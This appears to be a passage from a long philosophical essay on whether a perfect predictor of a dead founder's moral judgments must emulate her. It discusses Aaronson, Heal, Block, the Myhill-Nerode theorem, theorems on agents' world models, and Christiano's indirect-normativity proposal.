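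3. So a predictor that is reliable on every choice needs everything about the person that could affect a choice.
4. A system that has all this, and works out her choices from it, contains a copy of her.
5. So a predictor that is reliable on every choice contains a copy of her.

Aaronson calls the task of predicting someone this well "you-complete". The term is modeled on the theory of computation, where a problem is "hard" for a class if a method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. One of his students objected that a machine able to simulate one person could presumably simulate another, and it could hardly be identical to both. Aaronson answered that the machine might contain other things besides the copy, which would make the task "you-hard" instead. A perfect predictor of the founder built on a language model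 would be an example, because it would also contain a great deal about other people.

Another student suggested that a small amount of data would usually be enough to predict someone, and Aaronson agreed that it probably would. He had once written a simple program that guessed whether a person would next press "f" or "d" on a keyboard. It was right about 70% of the time, because people who try to type at random switch between the keys too often. Aaronson couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked. It failed with one student, who said he "just used his free will" and whose presses it guessed correctly exactly half the time.

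The argument is about predictors that are reliable on every choice, so a program that is right 70% of the time is not a counterexample. If its guesses were independent, its chance of getting 20 in a row right would be 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. But it did well on single choices without access to anyone's memories, and a single moral verdict may be just as easy to predict. If the founder refused to pay for anything that hurt animals, and would have thought of the brain tissue as a sort of animal, those two facts are enough to predict that she would turn the laboratory down.

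If the trustees can ask anything, they can make the founder's answer depend on any memory she could bring to mind. For example, they could ask her to say "yes" if her first teacher's name had an even number of letters and "no" if it had an odd number. People rarely settle moral questions by counting letters, but a predictor of every answer must also get such questions right. It could still do without details of her brain that affect none of her answers. Aaronson leaves open how fine the necessary details are and considers this a question for experiments. The strengths of synapses might be enough, or some of the information might be stored in quantum states that are physically impossible to copy.

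The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a predictor with all the information must contain a copy of the person. A clerk with the school's register could count the letters in the teacher's name without remembering her. If the founder added the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, anyone who knew the formula 100 × 101 / 2 could predict her answer of 5,050 without doing the additions. No method can find a shortcut for every program that has one, and a person's moral judgment may not have one. But the argument gives no reason to rule shortcuts out, and Aaronson presents the idea of a copy as an assumption to explore.

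### Thinking about the same subject

The second argument concerns how people predict each other. According to "theory theory", they use a largely unconscious theory about how beliefs, desires and actions are connected. According to "simulation theory", they use their own minds, by imagining themselves in the other person's position. The philosopher Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, defends a version of simulation theory. She holds that the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts are about. In later work she called this shared thinking about a subject "co-cognition". Her argument has four steps:

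1. Where a person's thinking about a subject leads depends on which considerations seem relevant to her and how they bear on each other.
2. No general theory of minds that people could know says which considerations these will be.
3. Without such a theory, the only way to find out is to start from her beliefs and aims and think about the subject.
4. So anyone who wants to foresee where her thinking will lead must think about the subject too.

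Heal accepts that people know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but she doubts that such truths could ever yield a specific prediction. One reason is the frame problem, which researchers in artificial intelligence ran into when they tried to program machines to reason. A reasoner has to pick out the few background facts that matter from an enormous number that don't, and nobody had found a general rule for doing so. Theory theory implies that every child has already learned such a rule without noticing. This difficulty makes the second premise plausible, but Heal says she does not try to prove it.

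Suppose a trustee knows that the founder hated cruelty, trusted doctors and kept her promises. The trustee can't infer from general truths about minds whether the founder would have asked if the people who donated the cells knew what the laboratory planned, or whether she would have worried that the tissue, unlike an injured dog, can't be comforted. To discover these considerations, the trustee has to think about tissue, donors and pain. If Heal is right, a predictor that contained only correlations between people's opinions, and couldn't reason about brain tissue, would be badly equipped to predict the founder's answer to the laboratory's request.

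This conclusion is weaker than Aaronson's. An old friend of the founder who thought the request through from her point of view would meet Heal's condition without being a copy of the founder. Heal also limits her claim to how ordinary people understand each other, and leaves open whether science might one day predict thoughts differently. She is sympathetic to the view that it never could, but doesn't claim to have shown this. Her argument therefore doesn't directly apply to a computer.

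Thinking well about the subject may not be enough to predict a person's answers either. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, Nichols and Stich (1998) discuss Heal's later suggestion that co-cognition works because people's thoughts tend to follow real connections between things. They imagine Pam and Sam, who share a thoroughly false religion. Pam can predict Sam's religious beliefs very well because she makes the same mistakes. By the same reasoning, a predictor would have to share the founder's confusions to predict the founder's answers.

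Nichols and Stich also argue that prediction doesn't require co-cognition. In one of their examples, Jack knows nothing about Pam's religion. He learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", and that hostile bekongs succeed unless something "debinates" the victim. He also learns other beliefs of hers that imply nothing will debinate Sam. Jack can work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear without knowing what this means.

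Heal answered that Jack still understands the logic of Pam's beliefs, including words like "unless". Nichols and Stich therefore describe another believer, Cam, whose sect uses two symbols, "\*" and "%", that Jack can't interpret. Jack knows only that members who have believed something of the form "*p* \* *q*" for more than three days also come to believe "%*q*". If Cam has held a belief of the first form for several weeks, Jack can predict the second without understanding any part of it.

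Perhaps Heal means only that people usually predict what someone will conclude by thinking about the same subject themselves, and would not know how to do it otherwise. Nichols and Stich agree with that, but they think nobody has ever denied it. They say the obvious way to predict what a colleague will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789 is to do the sum yourself.

Their examples show that prediction without co-cognition is possible. But in each one, somebody gives Jack exactly the beliefs and rules he needs. When a moral question is new, nobody knows which of the founder's thousands of beliefs to give him, and Heal claims that no general theory could select them. So the examples are least convincing for the kind of question that most concerns the trustees. A predictor built on a language model might avoid this difficulty in the way Heal describes. Its training text covers neurons, consent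 and pain as well as people's opinions, so it could use what it had learned about those subjects to work out how the founder would have reasoned about them.

### Answers from a stored table

The philosopher Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that seems to refute both arguments. Its programmers list every typed conversation that someone could have with it in an hour, choosing a sensible reply at each point. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He suggests that the programmers might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, working them out from a psychological or physiological theory of her. A similar list for the founder could give all her answers without containing a copy of her or thinking about brain tissue.

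The size of the table depends on how many questions it has to cover. Suppose the trustees ask 20 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. If the founder's earlier answers had no effect on her later ones, 20 entries would do. If they could affect her later ones, the table needs an entry for every possible series of earlier answers:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1

That is about a million entries, which would easily fit on a phone. With 300 questions, the number is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The table gets much larger if the trustees can also choose what to ask. If they choose each of 20 questions from a list of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of questions. Block's rough figure for an hour of free conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

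Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. His example also shows that it is logically possible to match all of the founder's answers without thinking as she did. The size of the table doesn't undermine this point, but it does mean that no real predictor could answer unrestricted questions by looking them up. A real predictor would have to work out its answers from something far smaller than the table, and it might still do so differently from the founder. Whether exact agreement would limit how different its method could be is a mathematical question that the size of the table doesn't settle.

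A table for 20 questions is practical, but somebody has to fill it in. Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters do the thinking. In the same way, the programmers did the thinking behind Aunt Bertha's replies when they worked them out. The founder is dead, so the builders would have to get most of their million entries from an emulation or another predictor. The table could then store that record's answers but not replace it.

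An emulation avoids the table's explosive growth because it uses the same program for every question. Block describes an extreme version, a machine that computes the path of every particle in your body. It could imitate you for a decade with much the same equipment as for an hour, because it would keep solving the same equations. Block thinks even this machine would not be intelligent, since it would be calculating the paths of particles in order to imitate someone doing philosophy. If he is right, an emulation could go through steps corresponding to the founder's thinking without thinking. The trustees only want her verdict, so this would not matter to them.

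McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that we can't simply assume that the table is mindless. McDermott starts with a computer model of a person's mind. An automatic procedure could replace the model's calculations with stored results until only a table was left. In McDermott's view, anyone who credits the original model with mental states should credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

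McDermott also points out that a convincing table would have to store pauses as well as words. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so people could tell her apart from a machine that answered both at the same speed. The trustees don't care how long the founder would have taken to answer, so their record doesn't have to match the timing. But a test that also compared timing would reveal more about how a predictor reached its answers.

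### Whether a simulation is a kind of theory

The same philosophers have worried about the reverse, that a simulation of a mind is only another way of storing a theory about it. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, traces this worry to Daniel Dennett, who argued that nobody can simulate how a suspension bridge behaves in the wind without knowing a good deal about suspension bridges, and that the same must be true of minds. Alvin Goldman replied that people can simulate each other without a theory because their minds work in much the same way. They only have to start from the other person's beliefs and desires and let their own reasoning run. An emulation's builders don't need a theory of the founder's mind either, if they copy the founder's brain correctly.

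Goldman's reply assumes that running a process is different from having a theory. That distinction is hard to maintain because people can have a theory tacitly, using it without being able to state it, as they do with the grammar of their own language. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, uses an account on which someone tacitly knows a rule if a single mechanism inside her causes all the steps that the rule would justify. Robins illustrates this with reading aloud. A reader tacitly knows the rule for pronouncing an initial "d" if one internal state produces the right first sound for every word beginning with "d", but not if she has memorized the sounds of words like "dancer" and "delusional" separately.

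By this standard, a simulation can qualify as a theory. Heal imagines a person who can disconnect her own heart and experiment on it. She feeds it the signals that climbing three flights of stairs would produce, sees it speed up to 120 beats a minute, and predicts that another climber's heart will do the same. The heart's size and the resilience of its muscle each affect many predictions, as the axioms of a theory would. She therefore has a tacit theory of hearts because she has a heart she can test. An emulation of the founder's brain would be a tacit theory of the founder for the same reason.

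Davies replies that theorizing about the founder and simulating her differ in what the steps are about. Someone using a theory of her mind might reason from "she believes the tissue can suffer" to "she will think that damaging it is cruel". Someone simulating her reasons from "the tissue can suffer" to "damaging it is cruel". Even if the two sequences have the same structure, the second consists of thoughts about tissue, so the mechanism that produces it is not a theory of psychology.

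Heal objects that the person simulating still starts with one claim about what the founder thinks and ends with another, whatever happens in between. She prefers to argue from co-cognition. If thinking about thoughts is an extension of thinking about their subject matter, then theory theory is wrong to say that the two abilities depend on separate bodies of knowledge.

Robins thinks Davies's reply fails for decisions. She discusses an example from his later work with Tony Stone, in which Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B". He works out by logic alone that A follows, and predicts that she believes A. But suppose Yvonne will go to the zoo if she believes it is sunny. Vincent then has to keep track of whether she believes it is sunny or merely wishes it were, so his reasoning must represent her states of mind.

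*Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) finds little risk that simulation collapses into theory when people reason about what is true. But if Hume was right that beliefs can't move people to act without desires, it finds a very great risk when they reason about what to do. The laboratory's request involves both kinds of reasoning, because the founder would have had to decide whether the tissue could suffer and then whether to pay for the research.

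The account of tacit knowledge suggests checking whether a predictor has one component for each consideration that moved the founder, and whether these components interact as the considerations did in her. This is a more useful test than whether the predictor is a theory or a simulation, which the trustees don't have to settle. A predictor that passed should extend her judgment to new cases, as the reader who knows the rule can pronounce a "d" word she has never seen. The reader who memorized her words might fail on the new one, although both readers pronounce familiar words the same way. On those words, they are weakly equivalent (they give the same outputs) but not strongly equivalent (they don't go through the same steps). Even a predictor that passed the test would not be a brain emulation, because its parts would correspond to considerations and not to neurons.

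### Unrestricted questions and limited lists

If the trustees had a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions, a slip of paper with the right 20 answers would match the founder on all of them. The slip would hold 20 bits of information, far too little to copy a person, and it would do no thinking. Matching a person's answers on a limited list is therefore very weak evidence that a predictor has reproduced the person's thinking.

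The case that predicting every answer requires reproducing the founder's thinking is much stronger if the trustees may ask anything. They could then make an answer depend on any memory she could recall, and a stored table of answers would be physically impossible. A predictor that always gave her answer would have to contain the information that shaped her answers and combine it correctly in cases nobody had listed. This is a large part of what we mean by reproducing her thinking, but it doesn't show that the predictor would go through the same steps, let alone simulate her neurons.

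The trustees' position is somewhere between the two. They may make only a few hundred decisions, but they don't know in advance what these will be, so the range of questions that could arise matters more than the number they eventually ask. Builders could safely leave out the name of the founder's first teacher, since no grant is likely to depend on it, but a grant might depend on the weeks she spent nursing her brother.

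The trustees could make their test harder by asking for reasons and following up on each one. A predictor that gave the right verdict by a shortcut might then also have to supply the intermediate steps. But people's explanations are sometimes inaccurate, as the choice-blindness experiment showed. To match the founder, a predictor would have to give the explanations she would have given, including the mistaken ones, and it could do that without reaching the verdict the way she did.

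## What exact agreement proves about the inside of a predictor

A predictor that always gave the founder's answers would not have to work as her mind did, but it would have to keep track of everything in her past that could affect a later answer. A theorem from the 1950s shows exactly how much internal structure this requires. Newer theorems about AI agents appear to require more structure, though it is doubtful that they apply to predicting a person.

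### Weak and strong equivalence

As the example of the two readers showed, weakly equivalent systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, while strongly equivalent ones also produce those outputs by the same steps, over corresponding internal states. *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) takes the stronger notion from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. On this account, strongly equivalent systems use the same algorithm and build it from the same basic operations. They can be made of different materials, so a computer could in principle be strongly equivalent to a person.

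Weak equivalence is much easier to achieve, because infinitely many algorithms produce any given set of outputs. But people can mistake a limited match for weak equivalence. Dawson describes PARRY, an early program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Its replies depended partly on running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and could tell them apart no better than chance. This didn't establish weak equivalence, which would require PARRY to match a particular patient in every possible conversation.

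### What a perfect match must keep track of

Suppose a machine answers one question at a time, and its internal state and the question together determine its answer and its next state. Two histories that a person might have had belong to the same class if every possible series of later questions would get the same answers after either one. For example, if the founder read a certain letter on a Tuesday, and reading it on Wednesday instead would never have changed an answer, the two histories are in the same class. If nursing her brother would have changed her answer to even one possible question, the histories with and without it are in different classes.

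Suppose a machine always agrees with the founder, and two histories leave it in the same state. It will answer all later questions identically after either history, because its answers depend only on its state and those questions. The founder would therefore have answered identically too, so the two histories are in the same class. This means that histories from different classes must leave the machine in different states, so it needs at least as many reachable states as there are classes.

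Each state the machine can reach corresponds to exactly one class, and when a question moves the machine to a new state, that state corresponds to the founder's new class. The smallest machine has one state for each class, and any two machines of that size are the same except for the names of their states. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved this in 1957 for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, and the same argument works for machines that answer questions.

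For example, suppose a judge grants an appeal only when the number of appeals she has heard, including the current one, is divisible by 3. Her possible histories fall into three classes:

| Appeals heard so far | Next ruling | Second ruling | Third ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, … | No | No | Yes |
| 1, 4, 7, … | No | Yes | No |
| 2, 5, 8, … | Yes | No | No |

A predictor with only two states must get some ruling wrong. It will be in the same state after two of the three shortest histories (no appeals, one appeal and two appeals), so it will make the same predictions after both, although the judge's rulings will differ. Checking every possible two-state machine shows that each makes a mistake by the third appeal.

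A predictor with three states can match the judge's rulings forever, however complicated her brain is. Her brain might have a million states because it also registers the weather, her sore back and the face of each person who appeals. If none of this ever affects a ruling, the predictor can leave it out. Anyone who knew the state of her brain could work out the state of the predictor, but they couldn't work out the state of her brain from the predictor's.

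Two systems can agree on every ruling even when neither system's state determines the other's. Suppose the judge counts to 9 before starting again, the predictor counts to 6, and both say yes at every multiple of 3. When the judge is at 1, the predictor may be at 1 or 4, and when the predictor is at 1, the judge may be at 1, 4 or 7. Their states correspond only in the remainder after dividing by 3, which is all the rulings depend on. Exact agreement therefore determines the structure of the judgment but not the structure of the brain.

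The founder wavered, unlike this judge, but the argument can allow for that. Two histories are in the same class if they give the same probabilities for the answers to every later question:

*J*(*h*₁ + *c*, *q*) = *J*(*h*₂ + *c*, *q*) for every continuation *c* and question *q*

A predictor that outputs her exact probabilities, and changes state in a fixed way after each question and answer, still needs a separate state for each class, but a machine that imitates her by making hidden random choices can sometimes need fewer states.

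### How much freedom is left

The number of classes may be enormous even if the memory needed to distinguish them is small. If the 100 yes-or-no features imagined earlier were independent and could each affect some answer, a predictor could record the founder's class in 100 bits. If ten million such features mattered, it would need 1.25 megabytes. Nobody knows how many such features matter, but the theorem gives no reason to think the number is close to the number of synapses in her brain.

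The theorem also sets no upper limit on memory, so a perfect predictor could avoid sorting her history. A predictor built on a language model may keep a transcript and reread it before each answer. Its state after three appeals then differs from its state after six, although the judge would treat the two histories alike. We can assign each transcript to the right class, as the theorem requires, but we could do the same with a tape recording. Block's stored table of conversations also satisfies the theorem, because each place in the table corresponds to a class. A predictor has to merge histories as the judge does only if it has little spare memory.

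The theorem constrains what happens between a question and its answer even less. The founder might have spent an hour thinking about the laboratory, first about the people who donated the cells and then about whether the tissue could suffer. In the theorem, the whole hour is one step. A predictor could skip this reasoning, or consider the tissue first, as long as it gave the same answer and ended in a state that led to the same later answers.

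The predictor would have less room for shortcuts if the trustees could stop it after any minute and ask what the founder would say at that point in her thinking. Because they could interrupt at any time, it would have to be able to give her half-formed view at every minute. If we treat the passing of each minute as an input, the theorem requires the predictor's states to follow the classes of her thinking minute by minute. This brings exact agreement closer to strong equivalence, but the predictor still wouldn't have to reproduce anything in her brain that could never affect an answer, however the trustees timed their questions.

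### Theorems about agents that cope with change

Agents that succeed in many different situations may need to know more about how the world works. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe an environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The probability of each value of a variable depends on the values of its direct causes. An agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best expected score available.

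Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the variables in the environment that affect its score.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works, so that some change in the environment would change it.
- The agent makes the best decision after every "local intervention" and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that looks only at that variable, for example by fixing it at one value.
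- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how widely the scores spread without changing the average.

Under these assumptions, someone who knew the agent's decisions in all these situations could reconstruct the causal network among all the variables that affect its score, including the arrows and the probabilities. In this sense the agent must have learned a causal model of its environment.

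A simple case shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether someone will say yes, which happens with a probability θ that we don't know. An experimenter tells the agent that with probability *p* he will force the answer to be no, and will otherwise leave it alone. The probability of a yes is now (1 − *p*)θ, so an agent that always makes the best guess will switch from yes to no when

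(1 − *p*)θ = 1/2

If the agent switches at *p* = 0.375, θ must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly look for the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

The result is weaker for agents that make mistakes. If an agent's regret is at most δ, the recovered probabilities are approximate, and the limit on their errors grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstruction may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make near-optimal decisions.

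Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue long sequences of goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its behavior then determines the environment's transition probabilities. If *P* is the true probability of one transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

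√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 when *n* is 101 and 0.0075 when *n* is 10,001. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore contain an accurate model of the transitions, even if it often fails.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30% of the time. The agent can aim for this to happen at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or more than *k* times. The best agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 29 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 30, because in each case that outcome is more likely. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen, and the value of *k* at which it switches shows that the probability is about 0.3.

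Richens and colleagues also show that an agent whose goals extend only one step ahead can be perfect without its behavior revealing anything about the transition probabilities. People sometimes cite an older result, the good regulator theorem, as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that any fixed rule for acting qualifies as a model under this theorem, even one that takes the same action in every state.

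*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that fails half the time could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin. The error still shrinks as the plans get longer, but the bounds on it are looser than for agents that don't randomize.

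Partial observation matters less than one might expect because Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the environment's true states, including states the agent can't see. The agent might therefore achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know how the hidden states change. For example, if every state looked the same, its behavior wouldn't have to depend on the hidden transitions.

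### Treating the person as the environment

We can apply the 2024 theorem to the founder by treating her as the environment and the predictor as the agent. The variables include the facts of a grant application, the beliefs and feelings they cause in her, and her answer. The predictor scores a point for each correct guess. Its guesses don't affect her answers, and the best guess depends on how she thinks, so the theorem's first two assumptions hold.

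The third assumption does not hold here. A new question changes the facts that go into her judgment, but the theorem also requires changes to the mechanisms that turn those facts into an answer. In Richens and Everitt's example of a prediction task, the agent has to cope with changes to the labels it predicts as well as to the inputs. If the predictor sees every fact that matters, changing how often each kind of application arrives doesn't change the best guess about any particular one. Perfect guesses on every application would show which answer she was most likely to give to each, but not how she got from the facts to that answer.

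To apply the theorem to the founder's feelings, we would need a predictor that was also right about altered versions of her. For example, it would have to predict what she would say about the brain tissue if no facts could move her to pity but everything else in her mind worked as before. Ordinary life provides a few rough versions of such changes, such as exhaustion or a drug that dulls feelings. A predictor that was right after every change of this kind, and every combination of them, would have to contain the causal links between the facts, her pity and her verdict.

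The variables we change also determine what kind of model the theorem gives us. If we change only her beliefs and feelings, we get a model of how these affect her answers. To conclude that a predictor contained a model of her neurons, we would have to know that it predicted her answers correctly after arbitrary changes to her neurons. The trustees have no reason to ask about such changes, and nobody knows how most of them would have affected her answers.

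The 2025 theorem fits even less well, because it is about steering an environment rather than predicting it. It would better suit a fundraiser who could lead the founder through any sequence of states, such as doubting a project, visiting it, and then paying for it. If he could do this almost as well as possible for every long sequence, the theorem suggests that he must have learned how each thing he said was likely to change her.

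Even then, the founder would violate some of the theorem's assumptions. Nobody could see her full state of mind or return her to the state she was in before she read a certain book. Cifuentes' extension allows for hidden states, but it still requires success at goals defined by those states. The trustees can check only her answers, which are observations, and even perfect success at goals about observations need not reveal anything about the hidden states behind them.

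A predictor that gives the right probability of each answer after every history is already a model of how she answers. The trustees can draw this part of the conclusion without a theorem, but they can't infer from the theorems that the predictor also models the hidden processes that produced her answers.

### An emulation of what?

Whether a perfect predictor would be an emulation depends on which features of the person it has to reproduce:

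| What the predictor reproduces | What has to match | Does exact agreement guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers | Every answer after every history | Yes |
| Her reasoning steps | What she considered, and how each consideration led to the next | Only as far as possible questions could reveal it |
| Her neurons | The parts of her brain and how they interact | No |

A perfect predictor would, by definition, reproduce the founder's answers. To do this, it would have to distinguish every pair of histories that could lead to different answers, and update these distinctions as she would, so it would contain more than a list of her opinions. But it would not have to be a brain emulation, because two systems can always give the same answers even if one has a million internal states and the other has three.

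The trustees would need other evidence to find out whether its reasoning matches hers. They could compare the intermediate steps. Dawson describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked a person to think aloud while working out which digits the letters stand for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The person took 20 minutes and spoke 2,186 words, from which Newell and Simon identified 238 states of knowledge. They then wrote a program with only 14 rules that accounted for 75% to 80% of the steps. This match in the intermediate steps is much better evidence of similar reasoning than a correct solution would be, since there are many ways to solve the puzzle.

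Mistakes can reveal steps as well. Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) discusses BUGGY, a model that explains children's errors in subtraction. Many errors that look careless come from consistently following a slightly wrong rule. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 52 − 38 as 26. A model that makes the same mistakes on new sums probably follows much the same procedure. Similarly, the trustees could check whether a predictor reproduces the founder's characteristic inconsistencies on cases its builders withheld. The same chapter warns that people who think aloud may leave steps out or invent reasons afterwards, so her accounts of her own reasoning would be weaker evidence than her mistakes.

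Such tests may still leave several candidate procedures. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that researchers can't work out which procedures people use without also studying the brain processes that carry them out. The founder's preserved brain might therefore help the trustees judge a predictor even if no one could simulate that brain.

A record of judgment only needs to reproduce the person's answers. If the trustees knew that a predictor would agree with the founder on every question after every history, they would gain nothing by asking whether it reasoned as she did. In practice they can't know this, so evidence that it follows her reasoning would give them a reason to expect agreement on questions they couldn't test. Matching her neurons could also provide such a reason, but an accurate record doesn't have to match them.

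### Approximate agreement

Every test is finite, and Moore showed that no finite test can identify a machine unless we know an upper limit on its number of states. We can therefore assume exact agreement in a proof but never observe it. This matters because a predictor that is nearly always right may have almost none of the structure that a perfect one would need.

Suppose another judge grants every hundredth appeal and rejects the rest. A perfect predictor of her rulings needs 100 states, but a predictor that always predicts rejection needs only one and is right 99% of the time. It is wrong only about the appeals she grants, which are all that distinguish her from a judge who never grants one.

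Even a large test can miss important errors. If a predictor gets 1,000 randomly chosen questions right, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a predictor that bad would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If a judge grants every thousandth appeal, a predictor could miss that rule entirely by predicting that every appeal will be denied, and its error rate would be only 0.1%. The 0.3% figure assumes that future questions will be of the same kinds as the test questions.

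Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, illustrates this last problem with a box that produces electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer signal. An observer could easily model this pattern while knowing almost nothing about how the box worked. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If it sent French or German words instead, the pattern would disappear, although nothing inside the box had changed. The founder may likewise have refused every request from surgeons only because another charity in the town paid for surgery. A predictor could match all those refusals and be wrong as soon as that charity closed.

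Approximate agreement also proves something about a predictor's internal states if the errors are small in every case, not just on average. Suppose the founder would refuse a certain request with probability 90% after one history and 10% after another. A predictor whose probabilities are always within 30 percentage points of hers can't be in the same state after both histories, because no single probability is within 30 points of both 90% and 10%. It must be in different states after histories that lead to very different probabilities, but it may be in the same state after histories that lead to similar ones.

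A good average score doesn't guarantee even this. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues also requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal used in the proof. When they tested agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals. The agents' behavior still revealed the transition probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average over long sequences. This suggests that average success can sometimes be informative, but the environment was random and the researchers could choose which goals to test. A person's most important distinctions may appear only on rare questions, which contribute little to an average.

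The scores of real predictors prove much less than exact agreement does. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, a language model did almost as well with no personal data as with a person's full survey history. Without that data, it had to treat every participant as the same person, much as the one-state predictor treats every appeal as the same appeal. A predictor could therefore nearly match the better score without tracking anyone's history.

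## Would training on more data lead to an emulation?

A predictor that ignored the founder's history would get some of her answers wrong, and the more answers its builders had, the more likely they would be to notice. With enough data, perhaps the only simple model that fit all her answers would be an emulation of her. Christiano made a version of this idea precise in his 2012 proposal for indirect normativity.

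### The shortest program that fits a person

Christiano imagined putting a person in a box and recording her inputs, such as what she sees and hears, and her outputs, such as what she says. We would define the person as the simplest program that produces those outputs from those inputs. Nobody would have to scan her brain or choose which of its parts matter. An AI would then take as its goal whatever the program would conclude in good conditions for reflection. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, these conditions include a great deal of computing power and the ability to copy oneself.

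The definition can be exact even if nobody ever runs the program. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. That number is definite even though nobody can count the primes. Mathematicians can still estimate it, and an AI might be able to estimate the person's conclusion in the same way. Christiano claimed that the proposal was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

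"Simplest" here means shortest. The length *L* of a program is the number of bits (zeros and ones) it takes to write it in some programming language. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost always has to list them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains a standard way of turning lengths into probabilities, which gives each program a starting weight of:

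2^(−*L*)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so if two programs fit the data equally well, their relative probability depends only on their lengths. Suppose the rule that ranks outcomes by average welfare takes five more bits to write than the rule that ranks them by total welfare, because it includes a division. Since the founder's decisions fit both rules, the total rule is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable. Under the shortest-program definition, she would prefer the 20 people at level 5 to the 10 people at level 8 because of a difference in program length that has nothing to do with her. In a language with a built-in instruction for averages, the average rule might be shorter and the answer might change.

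### Why fragility could help

In *What is paul-boxing?*, an online exchange about his proposal, Christiano argues that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify in this way, rather than harder. A small mistake in a simulated brain could stop it from thinking sensibly, but the simulation would then soon make bad predictions, and observations of the person would quickly rule it out. He accepts that a computer would also stop working if someone flipped some of its bits at random, but this doesn't make a working computer harder to predict.

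The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the founder gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, the correct program predicts this, and a faulty program gives her usual answer a probability of *q*. On average, each answer favors the correct program by this many bits:

0.9 log₂(0.9 / *q*) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / (1 − *q*))

If *q* is 0.8, this is about 0.053 bits. If the fault is so serious that the program can only guess, *q* is 0.5 and each answer provides about 0.53 bits. If the faulty program is 1,000 bits shorter than the correct one, cancelling this advantage takes about 19,000 answers when the fault is mild and about 1,900 when it is serious.

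However, the argument works only for faults that affect the recorded answers. Thousands of conversations about the founder's garden would not reveal that an emulation lacked the brain chemistry of distress. Brains are also less fragile in some respects than the argument requires, as the crab circuits showed. The differences that a brain normally tolerates don't change ordinary behavior, so records of that behavior can't show which of them are present.

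### A universe in place of a person

Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the shortest program for a person's behavior might not describe the person at all. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of her behavior may consist mostly of that description, and we would then have learned nothing about her in particular.

The shortest way to do something can be roundabout, as a simpler example shows. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a version of the programming language Python in which programmers have to type every letter of an instruction ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to use one command that switches to ordinary Python, then write the program normally. Similarly, a program could predict what someone will type by simulating her and her surroundings, the whole Earth, or the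 whole universe from its beginning. The universe would take far longer to simulate, but only the length of the program counts, and the universe's starting state may be much easier to describe than the Earth with all its oceans and people.

The universe program also needs instructions for finding one person's typing among everything else, and the essay acknowledges that these could be very complicated. If physics involves chance, the program would also have to record the outcomes of chance events, which might make it longer than a direct description of the person.

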